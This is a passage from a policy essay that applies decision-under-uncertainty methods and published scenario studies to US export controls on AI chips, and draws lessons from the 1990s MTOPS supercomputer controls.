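A *robust* policy has acceptably low regret in many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Some analysts pick the policy whose largest regret is smallest, a rule called *minimax regret*. Users of Lempert's method more often set a limit on regret and count the futures in which each policy stays below it.

An early study in Marchau and colleagues is close to the chip problem because it tested policies that change over time, in this case to cut greenhouse gas emissions. One option was a carbon tax that would rise every year but drop back to its starting level in a recession. Another was a subsidy for clean technology that would end when the technology reached a set market share or had clearly failed to catch on. The analysts tested four policies in 1,611 futures. Combining the tax and the subsidy gave low regret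 in most of them. The tax alone did better only where clean technology spread easily or climate damage was small.

So a government could be quite unsure about both questions and still have good reason to choose the combination. But the study assumed that later legislatures would follow the rules for changing the tax and ending the subsidy. That would be a large assumption for a chip policy that depends on future officials tightening or loosening it.

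### Assumption-based planning

Building a model of US–Chinese competition in AI would be difficult, and many people would distrust the result. *Assumption-based planning* needs no model. RAND developed it to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. The planner writes down what a plan takes for granted and picks out the assumptions that are both *load-bearing*, meaning the plan fails without them, and *vulnerable*, meaning events could plausibly overturn them. For each of these, the planner looks for:

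- a *signpost*, which is an event or threshold that would show the assumption is failing;
- a *shaping action*, which makes the assumption more likely to hold;
- a *hedging action*, which prepares for its failure.

In *Assumption-Based Planning*, James Dewar explains signposts, shaping actions and hedges using the example of dinner on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is a signpost, and booking a table is a shaping action. If the car is unreliable, repairing it is a shaping action and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedge.

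The case for chip controls might look like this:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| More compute keeps producing more capable AI | Smaller gains from each tenfold increase in compute | Little that export officials can do | Support wider use of existing AI |
| A lead in AI brings a strategic advantage | Rivals keep matching new abilities within months | Protect new methods from theft | Strengthen defences against AI-equipped rivals |
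| China can't replace the chips in time | Huawei's output and chip performance rise quickly | Agree with allies to restrict chipmaking equipment | Prepare a plan for reopening some sales |

Dewar is mainly concerned with assumptions nobody has noticed. In late 2000, a manufacturer's plans appeared to depend on the economic boom continuing. Its head of planning was surprised when Dewar's team pointed this out, and the market turned before the company had finished thinking about a downturn. Dewar also warns that a plan can introduce new assumptions. An adjustable chip control would rest on the assumption that officials can measure the signposts, agree on what they mean and act in time.

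### Adaptive policy pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) focuses more on the order of decisions. The method grew out of Dutch water management, where a dyke or a dredging programme can commit a government for decades. Planners identify a policy's *tipping point*, the conditions under which it will stop meeting its goal. They then estimate when those conditions might arrive and map the policies that would still be available afterwards.

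Marchau and colleagues illustrate this with an invented river, the Waas, which is often too shallow for ships. The target was to limit closures to at most about seven days a year, down from a past average of 29. Switching to medium-sized ships met the target for only a few years. Small ships or large-scale dredging met it for a century in all 30 futures, but either would have committed the planners early. They preferred to begin with small-scale dredging, which was cheaper and let them switch to either of those measures later.

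A plan like this needs a *trigger*, a value of some indicator at which officials agree to act. In an example from Helgeson, a rise of more than 10% in aircraft emissions at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport would trigger higher landing fees for the most polluting planes. The trigger has to come well before the tipping point, because the next policy takes time to work. Measuring the feared outcome directly often doesn't help. Severe floods, for instance, are too rare for planners to detect a trend in time.

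The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can change a chip export rule in a day, but chips that Chinese companies already own will keep running for years. If officials waited for a Chinese AI system to do serious damage before tightening the rule, the change would come too late to affect the chips that system used. They would need an earlier indicator, which will produce more false alarms.

An analyst with agreed probabilities can still use expected value, by drawing a tree of present and future decisions and calculating the best path through it. The pathways method is useful when people cannot agree on the probabilities but can see which choices would close off others.

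### Three chip policies in four futures

Suppose, for example, that the returns to compute turn out either steep or flat, and that Chinese chipmakers replace American chips either slowly or fast. The government can ban sales permanently, allow them freely, or adopt a control that it tightens or loosens as evidence arrives. The scores below are invented and represent the net benefit to the United States.

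| Policy | Steep returns, slow substitution | Steep returns, fast substitution | Flat returns, slow substitution | Flat returns, fast substitution | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 10 | 3 | −2 | −6 | 10 |
| Open sales | −10 | −3 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| Adjustable control | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The ban does best if returns are steep, and open sales do best if they are flat. The adjustable control isn't the best policy in any of the four futures. When returns are steep, it loses some of the ban's advantage because some chips get through before officials tighten the rule. When returns are flat, it recovers some sales but not the customers who have already switched to Huawei.

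The adjustable control is attractive because it never does very badly. Open sales have a regret of 20 in the first future, where they score −10 and the ban would have scored 10. The ban has a regret of 10 in the last future, where it scores −6 and open sales would have scored 4. The adjustable control's largest regret is only 4, so it is clearly the best choice under minimax regret.

To compare expected values, let p be the probability that returns are steep, and suppose that slow and fast substitution are equally likely. Averaging the columns gives:

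- permanent ban: 10.5p − 4
- open sales: 3.5 − 10p
- adjustable control: 4.5p

The adjustable control beats open sales when p, the probability of steep returns, is above about 0.24, and it beats the ban when p is below about 0.67. Two experts who accept the scores should therefore both choose the adjustable control, even if one puts the chance of steep returns at 60% and the other at 30%.

That agreement is fragile. An adjustable control needs people to monitor the evidence, and companies may invest less if they don't know what next year's rule will be. To account for this, subtract a penalty c from each of the adjustable control's scores. It then has the best expected value only when the chance of steep returns is between (3.5 + c)/14.5 and (4 − c)/6. If c is 1, that range shrinks to between 0.31 and 0.50, so the believer would prefer the ban and the doubter would prefer open sales. If c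 is more than about 1.8, the adjustable control never has the best expected value, whatever the chance of steep returns.

The best policy also depends on how fast substitution will be. With c back at zero, the adjustable control is best for p between 0.15 and 0.40 if everyone is sure substitution will be slow, and for p between 0.44 and 0.86 if everyone is sure it will be fast. Someone who thinks steep and flat returns equally likely would therefore choose the ban in the slow case and the adjustable control in the fast one.

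The scores could easily be wrong. The 7 in the first column depends on officials tightening the control reasonably early. If delay cut it to 0, the adjustable control's largest regret would rise to 10, the same as the ban's, and its range would narrow to between 0.32 and 0.42. So the table isn't enough to choose a policy. Supporters of adjustable controls still have to show that adjusting loses little and that officials will do it in time.

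### What keeping options open is worth

Waiting for evidence is valuable only if the evidence could change the decision. If all four futures are equally likely, the ban has an expected value of 1.25 and the adjustable control 2.25. A government that knew the future would always pick the best policy and average 5. The adjustable control therefore achieves only 1 of the 3.75 points that perfect foresight would gain over the ban.

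In this example, nearly all the value of foresight comes from knowing whether returns are steep or flat. A government that learned this, but nothing about Chinese chipmaking, would still average 5, because the ban is best in both futures with steep returns and open sales are best in both with flat returns. Learning only the speed of substitution would raise the best available average from 2.25 to 2.5. Different scores could reverse this. If a ban achieved nothing once Chinese chips were plentiful, even with steep returns, tracking Huawei's output would be much more useful.

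Real evidence also misleads. Imagine that officials get one signal about returns, and that it is right with probability s whichever kind of future they are in. They ban sales if it points to steep returns and open them if it points to flat ones. With the four futures equally likely, this strategy has an expected value of

10.25s − 5.25

A policy that relies on a signal to decide when to open sales beats the permanent ban only if the signal is right at least 63% of the time. If the signal were right half the time, the policy would be much worse than a ban, since officials would often open sales when returns were steep. The 63% threshold ignores any delay between the signal and the response.

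The starting point also matters, even for a flexible policy, because loose controls allow chip sales that are hard to reverse, while strict controls can drive away customers who are hard to win back.

Some proposals aim to make it easier for the government to change course later. The essay *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding heavy AI regulation in the short term while building up the government's capacity to act. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) criticised the Biden administration for beginning to base most of its AI strategy on uncertain projections about large models, and called for equal effort on other uses of AI for national security. Measures like these can accompany any of the three chip policies. They would reduce the harm from being wrong, but policymakers would still have to decide whether the chips can be sold.

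### Scenario studies of AI policy

Nobody appears to have published a full Robust Decision Making study of chip controls. Writers on AI policy have used simpler versions of the idea, mostly by describing a few possible futures and asking what each would mean.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) interviewed officials, companies and researchers about exporting American AI, mainly to countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It sorted their views into strategies of *control*, *diffusion* and *leverage*. Supporters of control tend to expect sudden breakthroughs soon, so they value even a short delay to rivals. Supporters of diffusion often expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and want American products established abroad before Chinese ones. Leverage means trading access to chips for concessions, such as better security or a break with Huawei.

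Leverage differs from the adjustable control in the table because its terms depend on what the buyer offers, not on what happens to AI and Chinese chipmaking. It also relies on a forecast, since American negotiators have to judge how much their chips are worth and how long they will stay scarce. They give away valuable technology for little if they guess too low, and lose deals to China if they guess too high.

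#### Two timelines

The ICLE brief, which compares Dario Amodei's short timeline with a slower one, covers only two of the four futures in the table. In one, AI advances early, while China still lacks good chips, and in the other, AI advances late, when China makes its own.

The pairing makes sense if Chinese chipmaking improves at a steady pace and only the date of the AI breakthrough is in doubt. But Chinese factories could improve faster than expected, or stay stuck for a decade. Intermediate dates for the breakthrough are also hard to fit into the two-way comparison. The researcher Nathan Lambert guessed it would come in 2030 or a little later, when China might have plenty of adequate chips but few excellent ones.

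ICLE also warns that export controls could make a war over Taiwan more likely, a danger that most discussions of timelines leave out. China relies on chips from Taiwan, which gives it a reason not to start a war that would destroy the factories there. Controls weaken that reason because Chinese companies that already can't buy the chips would lose less in a war and have more incentive to develop their own. The United States would still depend on Taiwan. If controls raise the chance of war even slightly, the harm could outweigh everything else in the table, however steep the returns to compute are.

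#### Eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser when the controls began, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems in the US government, published the most detailed set of scenarios in "Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026). They describe eight worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions: whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for "bounded and jagged" progress, which is impressive but uneven and eventually reaches limits; whether breakthroughs are hard or easy to copy; and whether China is racing to the frontier.

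| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Advice that bears on export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten to the limits of enforceability, across the whole chip supply chain |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Nothing specific on controls; protect compute, model files and key staff |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Chip controls are nearly useless if China has its own chips; otherwise they can buy time |
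| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Nothing specific on controls; use a brief lead to block rivals or strengthen defences |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Keep controls to slow China, but don't hinder the spread of American AI elsewhere |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Nothing specific on controls; share access with partners but keep critical parts at home |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Controls bring less benefit and in extreme cases may backfire |
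| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Nothing specific on controls; make American and allied systems the global standard |

The analysis discusses export controls explicitly only in the worlds where China is racing. In these worlds, the case for controls depends at least as much on how easily China can catch up as on whether superintelligence is coming. Controls remain valuable in World 5, where AI progress is bounded, but may be useless in World 3, where superintelligence is possible. A person's view on superintelligence therefore doesn't settle whether they should support controls.

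World 3 also shows that catching up can be easy for different reasons. If China can make its own chips, American controls can deny it little. If it catches up by copying methods or stealing models, it still needs chips to run the resulting models. A government that tracked only how quickly Chinese models matched American ones couldn't tell these cases apart.

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to use the scenario they think most likely as a base case, and to guard against the worst outcomes in the others. Officials would look for policies that work in several scenarios and find out which policies could be reversed. Intelligence agencies would track progress at the frontier, how quickly advances are copied, and Chinese investment, and the government would keep a plan ready for each scenario.

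This is a sensible planning exercise, but it leaves out the hardest part of an adjustable control. The article gives no scores, so readers can't tell how much benefit in World 1 would justify harm in World 7. It also doesn't specify how far an indicator should move before policy changes. Two officials could therefore accept the framework, look at the same evidence and still disagree about whether to allow sales of Nvidia's latest chip.

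#### Five assumptions

The research firm Rhodium Group used an approach closer to Dewar's. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025), in *Silent Saboteurs*, listed five assumptions behind US policy soon after the AI Diffusion Rule appeared and DeepSeek released R1:

1. Controls will hold back China's own chip production and widen the American lead.
2. They can keep Chinese AI companies from competing outside China.
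3. The United States can use its dominance in chips, cloud services and models to make other countries dependent on it.
4. American companies can protect their investments in leading models from imitators.
5. Demand for energy will grow exponentially along with demand for AI.

For each assumption, Goujon and colleagues described the forces supporting it, the forces that might stop it, which they called "arrestors", and developments to watch. Their analysis of chip production shows how much a broad assumption can depend on a technical detail, in this case who services older lithography machines. Chinese factories can't get the most advanced machines, but they can still make fairly advanced chips on older ones by printing the pattern in several passes. American engineers had to stop servicing these older machines, while Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies do so. Goujon and colleagues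 concluded that the American strategy was flawed as long as this gap remained, because every month of foreign support helped China's leading chipmaker improve.

That gives officials something specific to monitor and negotiate about, which the eight worlds don't. It also leads to a shaping action, since allies could agree to end the servicing. The allies' companies objected that Chinese engineers would quickly take over the work and that foreign firms would no longer know what the factories were doing. Ending the servicing might therefore help undermine the assumption it was meant to protect.

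The five assumptions do not include the forecast that more compute will keep producing better AI. Goujon and colleagues did consider the question, and argued that developers would use DeepSeek's more efficient methods to build bigger models rather than cut their compute budgets. Later evidence has mostly supported them. Still, the case for controls depends on that forecast as heavily as on any of the five assumptions, so an exercise in finding hidden assumptions ought to include it.

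### How the analysis can go wrong

Whoever decides which futures are plausible enough to include can in effect choose the policy. For example, the invented table could have one more column, for a future in which returns turn steep so suddenly that officials tighten the adjustable control too late. In that future, the ban scores 10, open sales −12 and the adjustable control −2. The adjustable control's largest regret is now 12 and the ban's is still 10, so minimax regret favours the ban.

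Adding another policy can have the same effect. Suppose someone proposes a complete embargo on technology trade with China, which scores 20 in the first future and −20 in the other three. Its largest regret is 24, so nobody using the rule would adopt it. But it raises the best possible score in the first future, which increases the adjustable control's largest regret from 3 to 13. The ban's largest regret stays at 10, so someone using the rule would now choose the ban over the adjustable control.

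Analysts can also bias a study unintentionally. Helgeson points out that scenario discovery describes the world in terms of what matters to one favoured policy, which can make it harder to judge the alternatives fairly. The usual remedy is to repeat the exercise with a different policy as the favoured one. For chips, analysts would search for futures in which open sales fail as carefully as for those in which a ban fails.

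Large organisations may be unwilling to revisit the scenarios they plan around. The US Defense Department plans its forces around an agreed set of scenarios, which Popper describes as the product of difficult negotiations among the armed services. Once the services have agreed, nobody wants to reopen the question, partly because a new scenario might threaten somebody's programme. Uncertainties outside the set are then no longer discussed. Commerce, Defense, State and Energy officials could easily do the same with a list of AI scenarios.

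A different objection is that minimax regret gives too much weight to extreme cases, however unlikely they are. It selects the adjustable control until the penalty for adjustability reaches 6 points, even though once the penalty passes 3, no set of probabilities for the four futures would give that control the best expected value.

Counting the futures in which regret stays below a limit avoids some of this, but the result then depends on the limit. With the original scores and a limit of 4, the adjustable control passes in all four futures and the other policies pass in two each. With a limit of 2, the adjustable control passes in only one. It seems better to report the results under several rules, along with the probabilities at which the preferred policy changes, than to rely on one rule. If a policy ranks first only under minimax regret, its supporters should say which disaster they would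 accept other losses to avoid and why they consider it likely enough to matter.

The most serious difficulty for chip controls is that policy affects which future occurs. Helgeson notes that decision theorists usually advise setting up a problem so that the futures don't depend on the choice. In the chip table they clearly do, since chip bans and equipment controls both affect how fast Huawei grows. Sullivan and Feldman accept that export controls can make catching up harder or easier, and they expect that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence.

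The table can account for this by giving each policy its own probability of fast substitution. If a ban raises that probability to 70%, open sales lower it to 30%, and the adjustable control leaves it at 50%, the adjustable control is best when the chance of steep returns is between about 0.21 and 0.89. If the ban instead comes with effective equipment controls and cuts the probability of fast substitution to 30%, it becomes better than the adjustable control once the chance of steep returns passes 0.48. So two people could agree about the returns to compute and about every score in the table, but choose different policies because they disagree about how Chinese chipmakers respond to controls.

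Chinese companies will also respond to the triggers. The press reported that Washington was considering controls on high-bandwidth memory six months before BIS imposed them in December 2024, and Goujon and colleagues note that this gave Huawei ample time to stockpile. A trigger written into a public rule could give even more warning. Chinese buyers could watch the same indicator as BIS and order as many chips as possible when it neared the limit. The control would then tighten only after they had bought what they needed.

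## The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

In the 1990s, the United States required exporters to get a licence to sell China or Russia a computer above a certain speed, and it raised the limit as ordinary computers got faster. This is the closest precedent for an adjustable control on AI chips. Officials had a published method for choosing the limit and a forecast of when it would go out of date, and both can be checked against later events.

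### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, trace the limit back to 1984, when the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their sales of supercomputers. The two governments first kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines, then replaced it in 1991 with a performance limit of 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A machine's rating depended mainly on how fast it could calculate and how many bits were in each number. Officials could work it out from the hardware specifications without running any software. Total processing performance (TPP), the main measure in today's chip rules, uses the same basic idea.

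The limit soon covered machines that few people thought of as supercomputers. When President Clinton visited the computer maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because the company's workstations, powerful desktop machines for engineers, now exceeded it. His administration proposed 2,000 MTOPS that September, but Japan would accept only 1,500, which became the limit in February 1994.

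In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe, Japan and other close partners were in tier 1 and needed no licences. Tier 2, which included South America and much of South-East Asia, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in tier 3, where the limit was 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Sales to tier 4 countries, such as Iran and North Korea, were practically banned. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, list the later changes:

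| Date | Licence limit for China and Russia (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose about 127-fold in eight years, doubling roughly every 14 months. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed an export licence for China under the 1996 rule.

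In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to replace MTOPS with *adjusted peak performance*. The new measure counts only additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, and its unit is the weighted teraflop.

### A floor and a ceiling

The 1996 limits came largely from *Building on the Basics*, which the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned from Stanford University. Goodman and colleagues argued that a control on computers makes sense only if some important military work requires very fast computers, some hostile country is capable of doing that work, and governments can keep that country from getting the computers.

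They turned these premises into a test. The limit has a *floor*, which is the speed of the fastest computers that governments can't control in practice or that the countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. It also has a *ceiling*, which is the lowest speed above the floor that some important military application requires. If F is the floor and C is the ceiling, a limit T is viable only when

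F ≤ T < C

A limit below the floor can't be enforced, and a limit above the ceiling allows the export of computers the policy is meant to stop. If no important application needs more than the floor, a limit serves no purpose.

To find the floor, Goodman and colleagues looked at what makes a computer hard to track: small size, low price, easy upgrades, large numbers in use, sales through dealers, and a second-hand market. One Silicon Graphics machine cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. Customers could buy the small version of such a machine and add processors without the manufacturer knowing. Goodman and colleagues assumed that a model like this becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships. That put the floor at 4,000–5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

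To estimate the ceiling, they asked military engineers to name the least powerful computer that could do their job. The question was unusual for engineers, who always wanted more powerful computers, and their answers were partly guesswork. One group of applications began at around 7,000 MTOPS and included radar imaging and the design of acoustic sensors. Another began at around 10,000 and included military weather forecasting.

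This left a gap, with the 7,000 MTOPS limit for civilian buyers at the top. But most military work already needed less computing power than the floor. A large share of the weapons research and testing projects needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and McLoughlin and Fergusson note that engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray rated at 958. Goodman and colleagues concluded that nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, the traditional reasons for the controls, could no longer justify them.

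They also expected the gap to change. The floor rises as ordinary computers improve, while the computing needed for a given task tends to fall as methods improve. A limit can stay useful only if new and more demanding applications keep appearing, so they recommended a review at least once a year.

### What GAO found missing

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised both halves of this analysis. It found no empirical evidence for the claim behind the floor, that the computers were uncontrollable. For instance, the number of machines at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. Goodman and colleagues had treated the cost of stopping leaks as intolerable without estimating it. Officials also could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the floor.

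In its analysis of the ceiling, the study covered only American uses of fast computers, although its sponsors had also asked what countries of concern could do with them. Its lead author told GAO that the government didn't have good enough data. The Defense Department hadn't assessed the threat either, because nobody had asked it to.

The Energy Department finished a study of nuclear weapons in June 1998, almost two and a half years after the limits changed. It found that faster computers could help China's programme most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. India and Pakistan, which had just tested weapons, could now make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. If the Stanford floor was right, export controls could no longer do much about this real danger.

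GAO also disputed how widely available the computers were. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad, and their few Japanese and European competitors faced similar export controls at home. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries couldn't readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The Commerce Department replied that this kind of *foreign availability* was an outdated Cold War concept because computers now moved easily through global markets.

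GAO and Commerce were partly answering different questions. GAO asked whether China could buy comparable computers from somebody else, and Commerce asked whether China could get them at all, including American ones. The same distinction applies to AI chips, since Huawei's production and the smuggling of Nvidia chips are different problems. A single estimate of "availability" would not show which of these two problems was making the control fail.

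Neither side had measured how often the controls were evaded. GAO asked government agencies for cases in which a country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer past the limit, and they supplied none. Some computers had been sold illegally, though. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained 17, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid an $8.5 million fine.

Inspectors could confirm that a computer was still at the right address, but they often couldn't tell how its owner used it, because that would have required experts to go through its internal records. China didn't agree to any inspections until June 1998.

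### How the forecasts turned out

Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. At that rate, it would double at least every 28 months. They thought the controls would remain workable in the short term but weaken considerably after that.

Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) reached a similar conclusion in a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They judged that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. There were plenty of military applications, but it had become hard to find one that was extremely important, that a hostile country was likely to pursue, and that controls could still seriously delay.

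The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, announced that the 1995 predictions had proved correct, citing the prediction that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The forecast for the floor had been almost four times that level, so the government should have applied a much harder test.

The chip data that officials used in August 2000 provide a better test of the 1995 forecast. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that the administration expected computers with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001. Extending the 1995 forecast at the same rate gives about 22,000 MTOPS for that date. The comparison is rough, because the Stanford floor included only machines that had been on sale for about two years, while the administration was counting machines that had not yet shipped. Still, the forecast looks fairly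 accurate for such a fast-moving industry.

The next increases came mostly from computers with more processors, not faster ones. In August 2000 the industry was about to release a processor rated at 6,100 MTOPS, and a computer with four of them would reach about 24,000. The 190,000 limit of January 2002 reportedly reflected Intel's Itanium, which was rated at 6,500, and a popular server that used 32 of them. Because the second machine had eight times as many processors of almost the same speed, even a perfect forecast of chip speed would have missed most of this change.

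### How linked computers defeated the measure

Buyers could also combine processors without buying a large machine, by networking ordinary computers into a *cluster* that shared a job. Each computer could be below the export limit even if the cluster was far above it, and the MTOPS rules had no approved way to rate a cluster.

In 1995, Goodman and colleagues thought most clusters were uncontrollable but decided not to use them to set the floor. The networks that connected workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer. This was a serious problem for weather prediction, where each part of the calculation keeps needing results from the others, but it mattered little for work that splits into independent pieces, such as drawing the separate parts of an image. They called for more research on clusters because the technology was improving quickly.

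By May 1999, according to a committee that advised the Commerce Department, people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed the figure in February 2000. This was two and a half times the limit the government adopted in August 2000. The fastest mass-market processors were then rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so about 20 of them would reach 70,000 MTOPS if their ratings were simply added together. GAO concluded that controls on individual computers were ineffective.

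But GAO also found that MTOPS was an invalid measure, partly because it could be badly wrong for clusters, so the 70,000 figure can't show that a cluster was as useful as a supercomputer with the same rating. Officials at the Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without software from a manufacturer, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. The controls couldn't keep China below 28,000 MTOPS, but they may have slowed the kinds of work that clusters did badly.

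MTOPS was a flawed measure even for single machines because it left out how much memory a computer had and how quickly it could fetch data. In 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that real systems' performance differed from their ratings by as much as a factor of two.

The advisory committee considered three replacements: counting processors, measuring power use relative to size, and using a standard performance test. GAO pointed out that none would solve the problem of clusters. Another proposal was to raise the limit to the performance clusters could achieve. The government more or less did this in January 2001, when it raised the limit to 85,000. That made the rule more consistent, but only by ending control over any level of performance a cluster could reach.

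### Six months' notice

Congress made the limit harder to change. A November 1997 law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise this level, but the change took effect only six months after he sent Congress a report justifying it.

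On 30 August 2000 the licence limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS, but the notification level stayed at 12,500 for six months, until the following February. The four-processor computers due that autumn would therefore have needed no licence, but their makers would still have had to notify the government of every sale to China. By February, Clinton had already raised the licence limit to 85,000, so the new notification level was out of date before it took effect.

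If computer performance doubles every d months, a delay of n months leaves a limit too low by a factor of

2^(n/d)

With the 14-month doubling time of the licence limits, a six-month delay makes the limit about 26% too low. With the slower 28-month doubling time from the Stanford forecast, the limit is about 14% too low. (Real chips improve in jumps, so the error can be much larger for a few months.)

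The gaps between reviews did more harm than the notice law. The 7,000 limit for civilian buyers dated from January 1996, and the administration didn't announce an increase until July 1999. The notice law can't explain most of that 42-month delay, which was long enough to make the limit too low by a factor of 2.8 at the slower growth rate and 8 at the faster one. Goodman and colleagues had forecast that the floor would overtake 7,000 by 1997 at the latest, so by their estimate the limit was unenforceable for about two years before the announcement.

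The waiting period brought Congress little analysis. The president's report was supposed to cover every significant military use of computers up to the new level. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer had identified 172 applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and GAO found that the August 2000 report discussed 22. The report didn't assess how any of them would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again found that a president's report had failed to justify a higher limit.

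Congress shortened the process in October 2000. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the change as cutting the notice for moving a country out of tier 3 from 120 days to 60, but changes to the limits also seem to have taken effect faster afterwards. The Bush administration announced the increase to 190,000 on 2 January 2002, and it took effect on 5 March.

The law was harder to repeal than to amend. In January 2001 Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls because there was no meaningful standard for them, but he kept them because the law required it. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repeal. The law named MTOPS, so McLoughlin and Fergusson thought even the switch to a new measure might need approval from Congress.

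### Which mistake did the damage

The 1990s controls had three separate problems. Officials could misjudge how fast chips would improve, they used a measure that ignored clusters, and they revised the limit too slowly. An adjustable chip control could have any of these problems, but each needs a different remedy.

Better forecasts of chip speed would have made little difference, because the government had a reasonably good forecast in 1995 and didn't act on it in time. An agency that reviews its limit every year also doesn't need to forecast far ahead, as Goodman and colleagues pointed out.

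Faster revision would have spared exporters licence applications for computers that China could get anyway, and a more realistic rule might have kept more of its credibility. The looser limits of 1996 had already cut the number of approved licences from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. But raising a limit sooner doesn't keep any more computing power from a rival, and at best it stops the government from maintaining a control that no longer works.

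The measure was the most serious of the three failures because it misled officials about what other countries could do. A perfect way to rate clusters would have made the limit more accurate, but it wouldn't have saved the policy, because the parts of a supercomputer had become consumer goods. Someone who buys 20 ordinary computers from a dealer and connects them at home never applies for a licence, so no official gets to calculate the rating.

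### Where AI chips differ

Having few manufacturers doesn't by itself make AI chips easier to control than the processors of the 1990s. The supply of those processors was concentrated too. Goodman and colleagues found that, with one British exception, all the main processors in parallel computers came from American companies or from foreign firms with licences for American designs. The processors were still hard to control, because the manufacturers sold the same ones by the million to ordinary customers around the world.

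The more important difference is that the most powerful AI chips go mainly into data centres, so a government can restrict them without also restricting office computers. Production is also more concentrated, since TSMC makes most of the leading chips and depends on ASML's machines. In 2000 a country could assemble a supercomputer from parts on general sale, but a country that now wants a large AI data centre without American technology has to build much of a chip industry first.

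The amount of hardware a rival needs has also grown. In 2000, about 20 good processors could match a controlled supercomputer, at least in theory, whereas training GPT-4 took roughly 25,000 specialised chips. Smuggling 20 processors into China could have defeated the old control for one laboratory, but 20 smuggled chips would make no noticeable difference to a company that wants to train a leading model today. Chip controls can therefore work despite leaks that would have defeated the computer controls.

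This advantage is smaller for some uses. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a modest shipment could be enough for a military unit that needs only a few copies. If AI chips are sold in the millions, tracking each one will also be much harder than tracking the computers of 1995, when companies thought they might lose track at somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines.

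Regulators have corrected part of the old measurement problem. The BIS rules of October 2022 covered supercomputing capacity as well as individual chips, and the November 2026 rule counts the combined power of the chips in a data centre. But TPP, like MTOPS, is a theoretical peak speed that doesn't reflect how well chips work together. A Chinese company with good networking equipment and software could get more from many weaker chips than their ratings suggest.

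BIS can change a chip rule in a day, without the six-month wait, but its reviews could still be far apart. If Congress sought more control over chip policy by writing a notice period or a particular measure of computing power into law, it could bring back the old delays.

The floor-and-ceiling test suggests that reviews need to be more frequent for AI. Suppose a dangerous application needs ten times as much computing power as a rival can get. In the 1990s, with a floor that doubled every 28 months and no improvement in methods, the rival would have needed almost eight years to close the gap. For AI, Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the rival's supply of compute also doubles every year, the rival would close the gap in about 16 months.

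Controls can outlast a rising floor only if more demanding applications keep appearing above it. In 1995 the applications in question were radar, weather forecasting and weapons design, and by 1998 convincing new examples were hard to find. For AI, the answer depends on the returns to compute. If returns stay high, each new generation of models will bring abilities that a rival with fewer chips can't yet match, so controls will still have something to protect even as older abilities spread. If returns fall, the important applications will drop below the floor one after another, and a limit on chips will have little left to protect, as happened with supercomputers.

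## Encryption, satellites, machine tools and other past controls

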